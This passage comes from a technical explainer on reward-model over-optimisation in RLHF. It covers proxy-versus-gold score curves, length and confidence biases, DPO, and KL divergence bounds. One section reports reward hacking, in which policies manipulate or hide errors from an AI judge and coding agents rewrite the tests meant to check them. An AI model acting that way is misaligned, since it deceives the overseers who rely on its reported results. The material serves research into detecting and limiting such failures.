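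Garrabrant's post also describes an extremal failure that isn't caused by scarce data. In his example, proxy and goal are correlated across a cloud of points, and every point outside a large circle is removed. As n grows, best-of-n first finds points that are high on both, then approaches the point on the circle where the proxy is greatest but the goal is only average. The circle represents the limits of what is possible, and at large n those limits determine which point is selected, even though proxy and goal are correlated.

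### Features that go with quality but do not cause it

Longer answers in preference data are often better because they contain more information. A reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimisation can then produce longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues use this as an example of a causal failure.

The optimisation method may matter. Garrabrant observes that causal failures disappear if one selects among naturally occurring cases instead of intervening to raise the proxy. Best-of-n selects among answers the unmodified model wrote, so the long ones are presumably long for the usual reasons. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, so it can add length without adding information.

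Gao and colleagues expect causal failures to behave much like random error, producing smaller gains than expected. That is reasonable if the extra feature is harmless, but padding does harm if a judge values the reader's time. In the medical experiment at Scale AI, answers nearly tripled in length and did much worse on conciseness.

Length can also fail in the extremal way, if longer answers are better up to some point and worse after it. To distinguish the two failures, one could compare equally long answers from the reference model and the trained policy. If only the policy's answers are bad, the policy is writing long answers without whatever used to make answers long. If both are bad, the answers are too long.

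Other features work similarly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether such biases persist in five newer reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

The researchers tested for length bias by having each reward model choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to school mathematics problems. The correct answer came in a normal version, averaging 171 words, and a wordy version, averaging 477. Since both versions are correct, a reward model without a length bias should choose them over the incorrect answer equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small text-analysis network, did no better than chance with the normal version but usually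 chose the wordy one. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

All five also penalised uncertainty. When the correct answer began with words such as "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. It may be reasonable to score a hesitant correct answer below a confident correct one, but here the hesitation often pushed it below a wrong answer. When both answers were wrong, all five significantly preferred the confident one.

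Whether a policy exploits a bias depends on what else it can exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of these same reward models, with a length penalty at three strengths, including zero. Without the penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and its accuracy stayed where they had started. With it, answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The researchers ran four random seeds at each strength, so an unlucky run probably doesn't explain the result. Perhaps hedges were among the easiest words to cut, since the reward model already gave hedged answers lower scores.

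### When the policy works against its evaluator

The adversarial type requires an agent with aims of its own. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it in their experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The failures described so far do not require deliberate manipulation, and they can occur even if the policy has no information that a reward model exists.

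*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent examples: policies that manipulate a model acting as judge or hide their errors from it, and coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. A rewritten test is not enough to show a hidden aim, since training could reinforce this habit like any other. But a more accurate reward model would not necessarily prevent the rewriting, because it changes the measurement itself.

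### A worked example

A policy can lose while its score rises even with just one prompt and three possible responses. Response A is short and mediocre, B is longer and better, and C is longer still but full of false claims. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model has learned from comparisons of A with B that longer is better, so it scores A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2. The reference model produces A with probability 0.60, B with 0.39 and C with 0.01.

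The exact solution for KL-penalised training gives the policy for each penalty weight λ. For 1/λ = 1.5, multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(score/λ) gives

- A: 0.60 × exp(0) = 0.60
- B: 0.39 × exp(1.5) = 1.75
- C: 0.01 × exp(3) = 0.20

They add up to 2.55, so the new probabilities are 23.5%, 68.6% and 7.9%. The average score is 0.686 × 1 + 0.079 × 2 = 0.84, and the average true value is 0.686 − 0.079 = 0.61. The remaining rows are for weaker penalties (larger values of 1/λ).

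| 1/λ | A | B | C | Average score | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 23.5% | 68.6% | 7.9% | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 62.8% | 32.4% | 1.28 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.8% | 79.0% | 1.79 | −0.58 | 3.31 |

At first, optimisation improves the output by mostly replacing A with B. Later it mostly replaces B with C. The reference model produces B 39 times as often as C, but each increase of 1 in 1/λ multiplies the ratio of C to B by about 2.7, so C becomes more common than B when 1/λ passes about 3.7. The true value peaks well before that, when 1/λ is about 1.56.

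When the policies from the second and last rows each answer the prompt, with ties counted as half, the reward model prefers the last-row policy's response about 88% of the time. A judge who knows the true values prefers the second-row policy's response about 83% of the time. The reward model's scores have not changed since training began.

In general, as 1/λ grows, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value among the policy's current responses. This covariance is positive when higher-scoring responses tend to be better. In this example, it is 0.21 under the reference model, falls to zero at the peak and is −0.41 when 1/λ is 3. With the independent Gaussian errors from earlier, the covariance stays equal to Var(X) however far optimisation goes, so the average true value never peaks.

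### Why held-out accuracy can miss the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. Suppose they draw pairs of responses from the reference model and discard pairs of identical responses. About 96% of the remaining pairs compare A with B, and the reward model ranks all of these correctly. It misranks every pair that includes C, but those make up only about 4% of the test pairs.

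An accuracy of 96% would look excellent, and with human labels the remaining 4% would be hard to notice, because the hired raters in the summarisation study disagreed with the researchers on 23% of comparisons. But on pairs from the optimised policies, accuracy falls to 69% when 1/λ is 1.5, to 12% when it is 3 and to less than 1% when it is 5.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the errors. If the reward model gave C a score of 1.1 instead of 2, it would rank every pair as before and still be 96% accurate. But when 1/λ is 5, the policy would then give B 95% of the time, and its average true value would be 0.91 instead of −0.58. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies.

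They also prove a stronger result about attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. Such a repair might work, shift the pressure onto another feature, or make the policy worse. All three outcomes can produce identical results on a fixed set of test responses, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. Collecting more of the same measurements does not help to distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repair methods, and none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

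The theorem limits what a fixed test can guarantee. More accurate reward models may still produce better policies on average, but testing this requires training the policies and measuring them. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a particular repair by examining the responses that optimisation favours and tracking features such as length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. Best-of-n can provide such responses without training. In the three-response example, 100 draws from the reference model include C at least once about 63% of the time, and whenever they do, the reward model picks it.

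## At what point does more optimisation make the model worse?

Finding the turning point requires measuring the gold score at many levels of optimisation. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, using a large reward model as the ground truth, and much of the later work builds on the curves they fitted.

Their main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. In every comparison, the response with the higher gold-model score counted as the preferred one, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers optimised the policy against proxies of different sizes, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

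Gold-score curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and best-of-30,000 chose a description of a pothole, with 0.55, while the proxy score rose each time. The gold model was itself imperfect, since it gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge.

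### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple formula if one plots it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The gain is measured from the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains and β describes how quickly the gain erodes.

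For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (α/2β is the peak's location, although one chart caption in the paper gives it as the peak score.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the value of d at the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence.

Take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration. The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats.

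| n | KL (nats) | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Best-of-n over-optimises slowly here because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Raising n from 147 to 60,000 takes about 400 times the computation and loses a third of the gain. Few developers could afford the computation needed to lose all of it. But with a worse proxy that peaked at n = 5, the whole gain would be gone by about n = 68.

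For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at β times d. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β). At that point d is e times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 at a KL divergence of 20 nats, then falls to 0.70 at 60 nats, 0.39 at 100 and zero at 148. These figures are not comparable with the best-of-n table, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence to achieve the same gain.

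Dividing d and the gain by their values at the peak removes α and β from each curve. If s is d divided by its value at the peak, the share of the peak gain is s(2 − s) for best-of-n and s(1 − log s) for reinforcement learning.

| KL relative to its value at the peak | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
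| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are quite flat near the top. A developer who stops at half the ideal KL divergence gives up 5–9% of the possible gain, while one who stops at double gives up 8–17%. Under these formulas, finding the exact peak matters little, but guessing too low is better than guessing too high by the same factor.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning also extrapolated from lower to higher KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues had already seen the later data when they chose it. This formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated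 substantially worse.

The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, even though its curve looks simpler than the gold score's. The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d at high KL divergence, and its curve doesn't show where the gold score starts to fall.

### Does the curve have to turn?

Neither formula comes from a theory of why reward models fail, and optimising an imperfect proxy need not produce a peak in true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible outcomes as optimisation increases: true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. For best-of-n, the paper also presents a theorem that average quality can change direction at most once, which rules out more complicated patterns.

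The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the 10% of responses with the lowest proxy scores have a true quality of 0, the next 40% have 1, the next 49% have 0.7 and the top 1% have 1.2. Average true quality is then 0.755 for a single draw, 0.775 for best-of-2, 0.738 for best-of-4 and 1.02 for best-of-100. It rises, falls and rises again, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the better result. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

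This condition is plausible when the reward model is accurate on ordinary responses and inaccurate on the highest-scoring ones. Khalaf and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment with small open models, training proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and applying them to 12,600 responses per prompt. In some runs, the gold score again rose and then fell.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

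A larger proxy reward model delays the peak and raises it. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, for both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so proxy size affected the peak only through β.

The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β can move it a long way. In the example above, reducing β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises the gain there from 0.90 to 1.07. A developer who forecast the peak by fitting the curve to the early part of a run could therefore misplace it by a wide margin if they got β wrong by 10%, although the curve is flat near the peak, which would limit how much gain is lost.

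More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, though the constants changed less regularly than they did with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the researchers warned that it might be a quirk of their set-up.

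Another experiment tested whether the small datasets had simply given the reward models too few training updates. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on test data to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many updates as four passes through 2,000, reduced it to 0.655. Repeating the data did not improve the gold score after optimisation.

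Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* later reported an experiment that gives reason for caution. The researchers saved copies of a judge model during its training and used each copy to train a writing policy. A copy that was 79.2% accurate on test comparisons produced a better policy than a later copy that was 82.3% accurate.

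The original experiment leaves out several things that could move the peak in practice. The gold model stands in for human labels, but labels can differ from what people want, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to do the job. The experiment cannot detect this kind of over-optimisation. The proxies and the gold model were all built on GPT-3, so they may have shared mistakes that human raters would not make. The results also come mainly from one set of prompts with mostly default training settings, although a question-answering task produced similar-looking curves.

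### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find a formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The theory treats the quality of each possible response as a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, only a fraction p of all responses are relevant. Then, however the developer uses the comparisons,

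gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL budget limits the gain even when the reward model has no errors. In that case, best-of-1,000 sampling gains 3.24σ, while the formula allows at most 3.44σ for the 5.9 nats of KL it uses.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer has no information about the rest, so the data can at most identify the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log N) above average, so the limit rises slowly as data are added. If p is 1%, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, less than doubles the limit, from 2.23σ to 4.17σ.

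A well-designed set of comparisons can provably come close to this limit. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. This covers far fewer than 2M responses, but the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of responses, so for large budgets it is still within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The gain grows at the same rate if the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

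The paper recommends a KL budget K of about log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one cannot raise the limit much. Doubling the data raises the recommended budget by only 0.69 nats, and ten times the data raises it by 2.3.

Nobody knows p for a real model. With 300,000 comparisons, the recommended budget is 10.3 nats if p is 10%, 8.0 if it is 1% and 5.7 if it is 0.1%. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch. Even then, it assumes that the policy uses its KL divergence efficiently, and policies trained with reinforcement learning do not.

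#### A plateau or a fall?

The formula predicts that the achievable gain stops growing once K exceeds the limit set by the data, but not that it then shrinks. The paper's theorems do not prove its claim that a budget above log(pM) risks over-optimisation.

The proofs use an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons. A response that no comparison covers therefore gets an average score, not an accidentally high one. The policy's expected quality then equals its expected proxy reward, so a looser budget can never make the policy worse. Trained reward models, by contrast, sometimes overrate responses unlike their training data. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must come from this difference, because a shortage of comparisons alone is not enough to cause it.

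The paper's experiments test the height of the peak, but not its location or what happens after it. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they took the highest average gold gain over all n up to 8,192 and checked how it depended on M.

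The evidence that returns diminish steeply is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, √(log M). For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, because log M only doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two curves have almost the same shape. The square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits explained about 95–96% of the variation, and log M did marginally better for the smallest proxy.

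The same curve fits from 600 comparisons upwards, with no obvious threshold near 2,000, perhaps because the newer proxies started from more capable language models. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results therefore show the benefit of covering more prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The researchers did not test policies trained by reinforcement learning or use human preferences.

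### When there is no separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured how quality rises and then falls under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model to exploit.

DPO starts from the exact solution for KL-penalised training. Rearranged, that solution gives the reward in terms of the policy:

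r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer can therefore use the policy as its own reward model, with λ times the log-ratio as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then adjusts the policy directly to raise the probability that the formula gives to people's choices.

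Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of λ. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. In DPO, widening the difference between the chosen and rejected responses always lowers the loss. In SLiC, this stops once the difference reaches a fixed margin, while IPO penalises differences above or below a fixed margin. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

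As λ fell and KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. IPO was the least affected, and its largest model showed little or no decline. Most weakly constrained runs peaked in the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while KL divergence kept rising. Each win rate came from 256 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small dips in a single run could be noise. The overall pattern is more convincing because it recurs across methods and model sizes, and with a different model and dataset.

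Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which has the same form as their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support using the square root of KL divergence as the horizontal axis, but they cannot show which of the two formulas is right.

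DPO, SLiC and IPO have no separate proxy score to watch, and checking how often the policy's implied rewards agree with people's choices was a poor substitute. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO the correlation was weak, and it appeared only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better at predicting the win rate.

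Part of the explanation is that the loss depends only on the responses in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two equal probability, and two people disagree about which of them is better. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy also gives these two equal probability. It is therefore the same for a policy that gives each of them 50% as for one that gives each 0.1% and puts the remaining 99.8% on the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

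### Do larger policies turn sooner?

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger policy exploits a reward model's mistakes faster. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Having tested only two sizes, they called this evidence "very preliminary".

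Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, began to over-optimise almost immediately, sooner than the larger ones, and drifted much further at the same settings. This need not contradict the earlier result, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model. A smaller policy therefore means a smaller reward model, and smaller reward models also peaked earlier in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

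The results in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) are harder to reconcile with theirs. The researchers trained policies to write stories, using a 4-billion-parameter judge model to choose between pairs of fresh responses. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, gave the gold ratings. When the judge reasoned before choosing, gold ratings for the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the roughly 460 training steps. Ratings for the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and those for the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

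The decline could be large. In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a specialised judge model peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803 and ended at 501. A policy trained with the same judge before its specialised training peaked lower but ended higher, at 542.

However, the effect of policy size depended on the judge. With a judge of the same size that chose without reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450 and had the highest rating in the study. The two judges had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The peaks are given in training steps, while Gao and colleagues used KL divergence. A larger policy that moved further from its starting point with each step would peak at an earlier step even if it peaked at the same KL divergence. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy had moved less after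 the same number of steps.

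## What does KL divergence from the reference model measure?

A policy's KL divergence from the reference model limits how far its behaviour can have changed, but it does not show whether the change was an improvement. Published KL figures are easy to misread because some are totals for a whole response and others are averages per token.

### Estimating KL from samples

KL divergence is usually estimated by averaging sampled log-ratios. This estimate is correct on average but can be far off in a small sample. In the first KL example, the policy produced A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and their log-ratios were −0.92, −0.69 and 1.79. The true divergence was 0.75 nats, but a single draw has a 40% chance of being A or B, which gives a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative.

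John Schulman's widely used alternative adds π₀/π − 1 to each log-ratio. This term averages zero under the policy, so the estimate is still correct on average. The three values become 0.58, 0.31 and 0.96, and none is negative.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the extra term can also make the estimate much worse. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, older language model, to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 continuations of each of 512 prompts. The policy had drifted 6.76 nats from the reference model. With one continuation per prompt, the ordinary estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's had a standard deviation of 2.54 and averaged 6.28. Schulman's estimate varied so much because the reference model often wrote negative reviews and the policy almost never did, so π₀/π was enormous whenever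 the policy wrote one.

At each position in a response, both models already compute a probability for every possible next token. Amini and colleagues propose calculating the exact KL divergence between these two distributions at each position, instead of the log-ratio for the one token the policy drew, and adding up the results. This estimate is never negative, and its standard deviation was 0.11.

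The log-ratios of a response's tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole response because the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A KL of 0.05 nats per token is therefore 25 nats for a 500-token response. If training makes responses longer, KL per token can fall while KL per response rises. For example, a policy that goes from 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens to 0.04 over 500 doubles its KL per response, from 10 nats to 20.

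Common tools differ on whether they report KL divergence per token or per response. The sample code in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the textbook, sums over the tokens of each response. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, popular training software, defines the estimate token by token and describes the logged value only as an average over the generated responses. Mistaking a per-token figure for a per-response one can understate drift by a factor of several hundred. All figures below are per response unless stated otherwise.

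### How much can quality change?

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a limit on gain, one part of which depends only on KL. If the true quality of the reference model's responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference model can have raised average quality by at most σ√(2K).

The starting point is the exact solution for KL-penalised training. No policy can score more than λ · log Z on the penalised objective, so for every policy and every positive λ,

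average reward − λK ≤ λ · log Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference model's responses. (Here λ is only a device of the proof, and the policy need not have been trained with a penalty.) For a bell curve, log Z = μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²). Putting this in and subtracting μ from both sides gives

gain ≤ λK + σ²/(2λ).

This holds for every λ, so the tightest bound comes from the λ that minimizes the right-hand side. The minimum is σ√(2K), at λ = σ/√(2K).

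Half a nat therefore allows a gain of one standard deviation, 2 nats allow two, and 8 nats allow four. The same proof works with the reward's sign reversed, so 2 nats are also enough to make the average response two standard deviations worse.

The limit is too loose to be much use at the KL of many real runs. The summarisation policy that Stiennon and colleagues chose was 14 nats from the reference model, which allows a gain of up to 5.3σ. With that gain, its average summary could have been as good as the best of 16 million summaries from the reference model.

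Accuracy and other rewards with a fixed range do not follow a bell curve. For a reward between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a different inequality, which limits the gain to R√(K/2). Accuracy can change by at most 7 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats and 22 points at 0.1 nats. At 2 nats or more, the formula allows any change.

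### How common can a rare behaviour become?

The inequality behind the first proof also limits how much more often a policy can do something that the reference model rarely does. Give every response that shows the behaviour a reward of s, and every other response 0. If the behaviour's probability is p under the reference model and q under the policy, the best choice of s gives

K ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

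The right-hand side is the KL divergence when the only thing considered about a response is whether it shows the behaviour. A policy can reach this limit exactly by changing only how often the behaviour occurs.

For a behaviour that appears in 1 response in 100 and rises to half of all responses, the two terms are 0.5 × log 50 = 1.96 and 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) = −0.34, which add up to 1.6 nats. Rarer behaviours cost more, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their rarity:

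| Frequency under the reference model | KL to reach 10% | KL to reach 50% | KL to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.7 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

Real training runs easily reach these levels. The film-review model's 6.76 nats could turn a 1-in-3-million behaviour into half of all responses. In the summarisation study, the largest penalty weight mentioned earlier produced 3.8 nats, which could do the same for a 1-in-8,000 behaviour. The next largest produced 9.4 nats, enough for a 1-in-580-million behaviour. So if a developer reads a million responses from the reference model and never sees some behaviour, a KL of 10 nats doesn't rule out that behaviour in the policy.

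A model can have a small KL divergence from the reference model and still produce a rare behaviour much more often. Raising a behaviour's frequency from one response in a million to one in a thousand increases the KL by only 0.006 nats. If the behaviour is dangerous advice and the model answers a million questions a day, the number of cases rises from one a day to a thousand.

Reported KL is an average over prompts, so 0.14 nats could mean that the policy drifted slightly on every prompt, or that it drifted 14 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest.

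The bell-curve formula is unreliable when a few unusual responses are much better or much worse than the rest. Suppose one response in a million is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. The standard deviation is then 0.001, and the formula would allow a gain of only 0.0035 at 6.2 nats. But in the table, the valuable response can reach 50% at that KL, for a gain of 0.5.

### Why does reward grow with the square root of KL?

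Bai and colleagues plotted reward-model scores against the square root of KL divergence and got nearly straight lines for much of training. The lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel.

They explain this by considering a small change to the policy. Write the new policy as π = π₀ · (1 + εh), where ε is a small number and h is positive for responses that become more common and negative for those that become rarer. To a good approximation,

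KL = ½ε² · Var(h) and gain = ε · Cov(r, h).

For a small change of size ε from the reference model, KL grows in proportion to ε² because it is zero at the reference model and positive everywhere else, so its curve is flat at that point. Reward grows in proportion to ε because nobody had optimised the reference model for this reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a reward peak. Doubling a small change therefore roughly doubles the reward gain but quadruples the KL.

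Bai and colleagues stop at this proportionality, but the two formulas also supply the constant. Eliminating ε gives

gain ≈ ρ · σ · √(2K),

where ρ is the correlation between the reward and h. With ρ = 1, the change favours responses exactly in proportion to their reward, and the policy achieves the largest gain possible for its KL. With a lower ρ, some of the change has nothing to do with reward. If ρ is negative, the policy gets worse.

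The changes in real training may not be small. At 10 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model. Bai and colleagues still take the straight lines in their plots of reward against the square root of KL as a sign that most of RLHF stays in the small-change region. They could be right about individual tokens, since 10 nats over 500 tokens is 0.02 nats per token. If each token also makes a small, separate contribution to the reward, the total reward still grows with the square root of KL.

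A straight-line plot of reward gain against the square root of KL divergence is weak evidence about how much the policy has changed. If rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the exact solution for KL-penalised training gains σ√(2K) at any KL divergence K from that model, so the line stays straight even when the changes are large.

Bai and colleagues also make the bolder guess that the line might be an upper limit on reward at a given KL divergence. The bell-curve proof supports a limit of this shape, but an actual run can follow a line well below it.

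This applies to any reward. The lines in Bai and colleagues' plots show the proxy reward, and training keeps its ρ positive. True quality has a different ρ, which can turn negative.

### What KL leaves out

KL divergence measures how much a policy's output probabilities differ from the reference model's, regardless of whether the policy has improved or worsened. Suppose the reference model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. A policy that is right 75% of the time and one that is right 25% of the time both have a KL divergence of 0.13 nats from the reference, because the calculation uses only the two models' probabilities and not which answer is correct.

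*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result for training in which a program accepts or rejects each answer. It assumes the program accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The complete training record, including every response, reward and probability, would be the same whichever accepted answers were wrong. An adjustment that makes wrong answers rarer in one of these cases can make correct answers rarer in another. So no rule that uses only this record, including one based on KL, can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. That guarantee requires outside information, such as human checks of some accepted answers.

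KL also measures changes that don't affect quality. If the reference model uses ten greetings equally often and the policy always uses the same one, that adds 2.3 nats. Always giving the same response adds far more. If the reference model's log-probability averages −0.5 per token, a particular 200-token response has a probability of exp(−100). A policy that always gives this response has a KL of 100 nats, even if the response is ordinary. Something similar may explain much of the 250 nats in the summarisation study, where the policy used the same template to summarise every post.

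KL is a good predictor of one kind of damage, the loss of earlier abilities. Lambert describes an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which KL divergence on a new task explained 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot. They measured KL with the two models swapped, averaging over the reference model's responses. Their finding covers only forgetting, and a policy could keep all its earlier abilities while learning to exploit a reward model.

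### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The KL formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on n because best-of-n selects responses by rank alone. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. Once drawn, that response is selected if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could produce it, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹.

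KL is the average logarithm of this factor over winning responses, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For winners, log u averages −1/n, so KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same or have equal scores. Aminian and colleagues note that the formula is in general an upper limit. If the reference model has only four possible answers, all equally likely, the KL cannot exceed log 4, or 1.4 nats, however large n is. The formula can therefore overstate the drift considerably for prompts with short answers.

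The summarisation policy reached a KL of 14 nats through ordinary reinforcement learning. Best-of-n would need about 3.3 million draws per prompt to reach the same KL. Gao and colleagues suggest that the methods differ because best-of-n always starts from the reference model, while reinforcement learning makes each change on top of the last one. KL grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n and, without a penalty, roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning.

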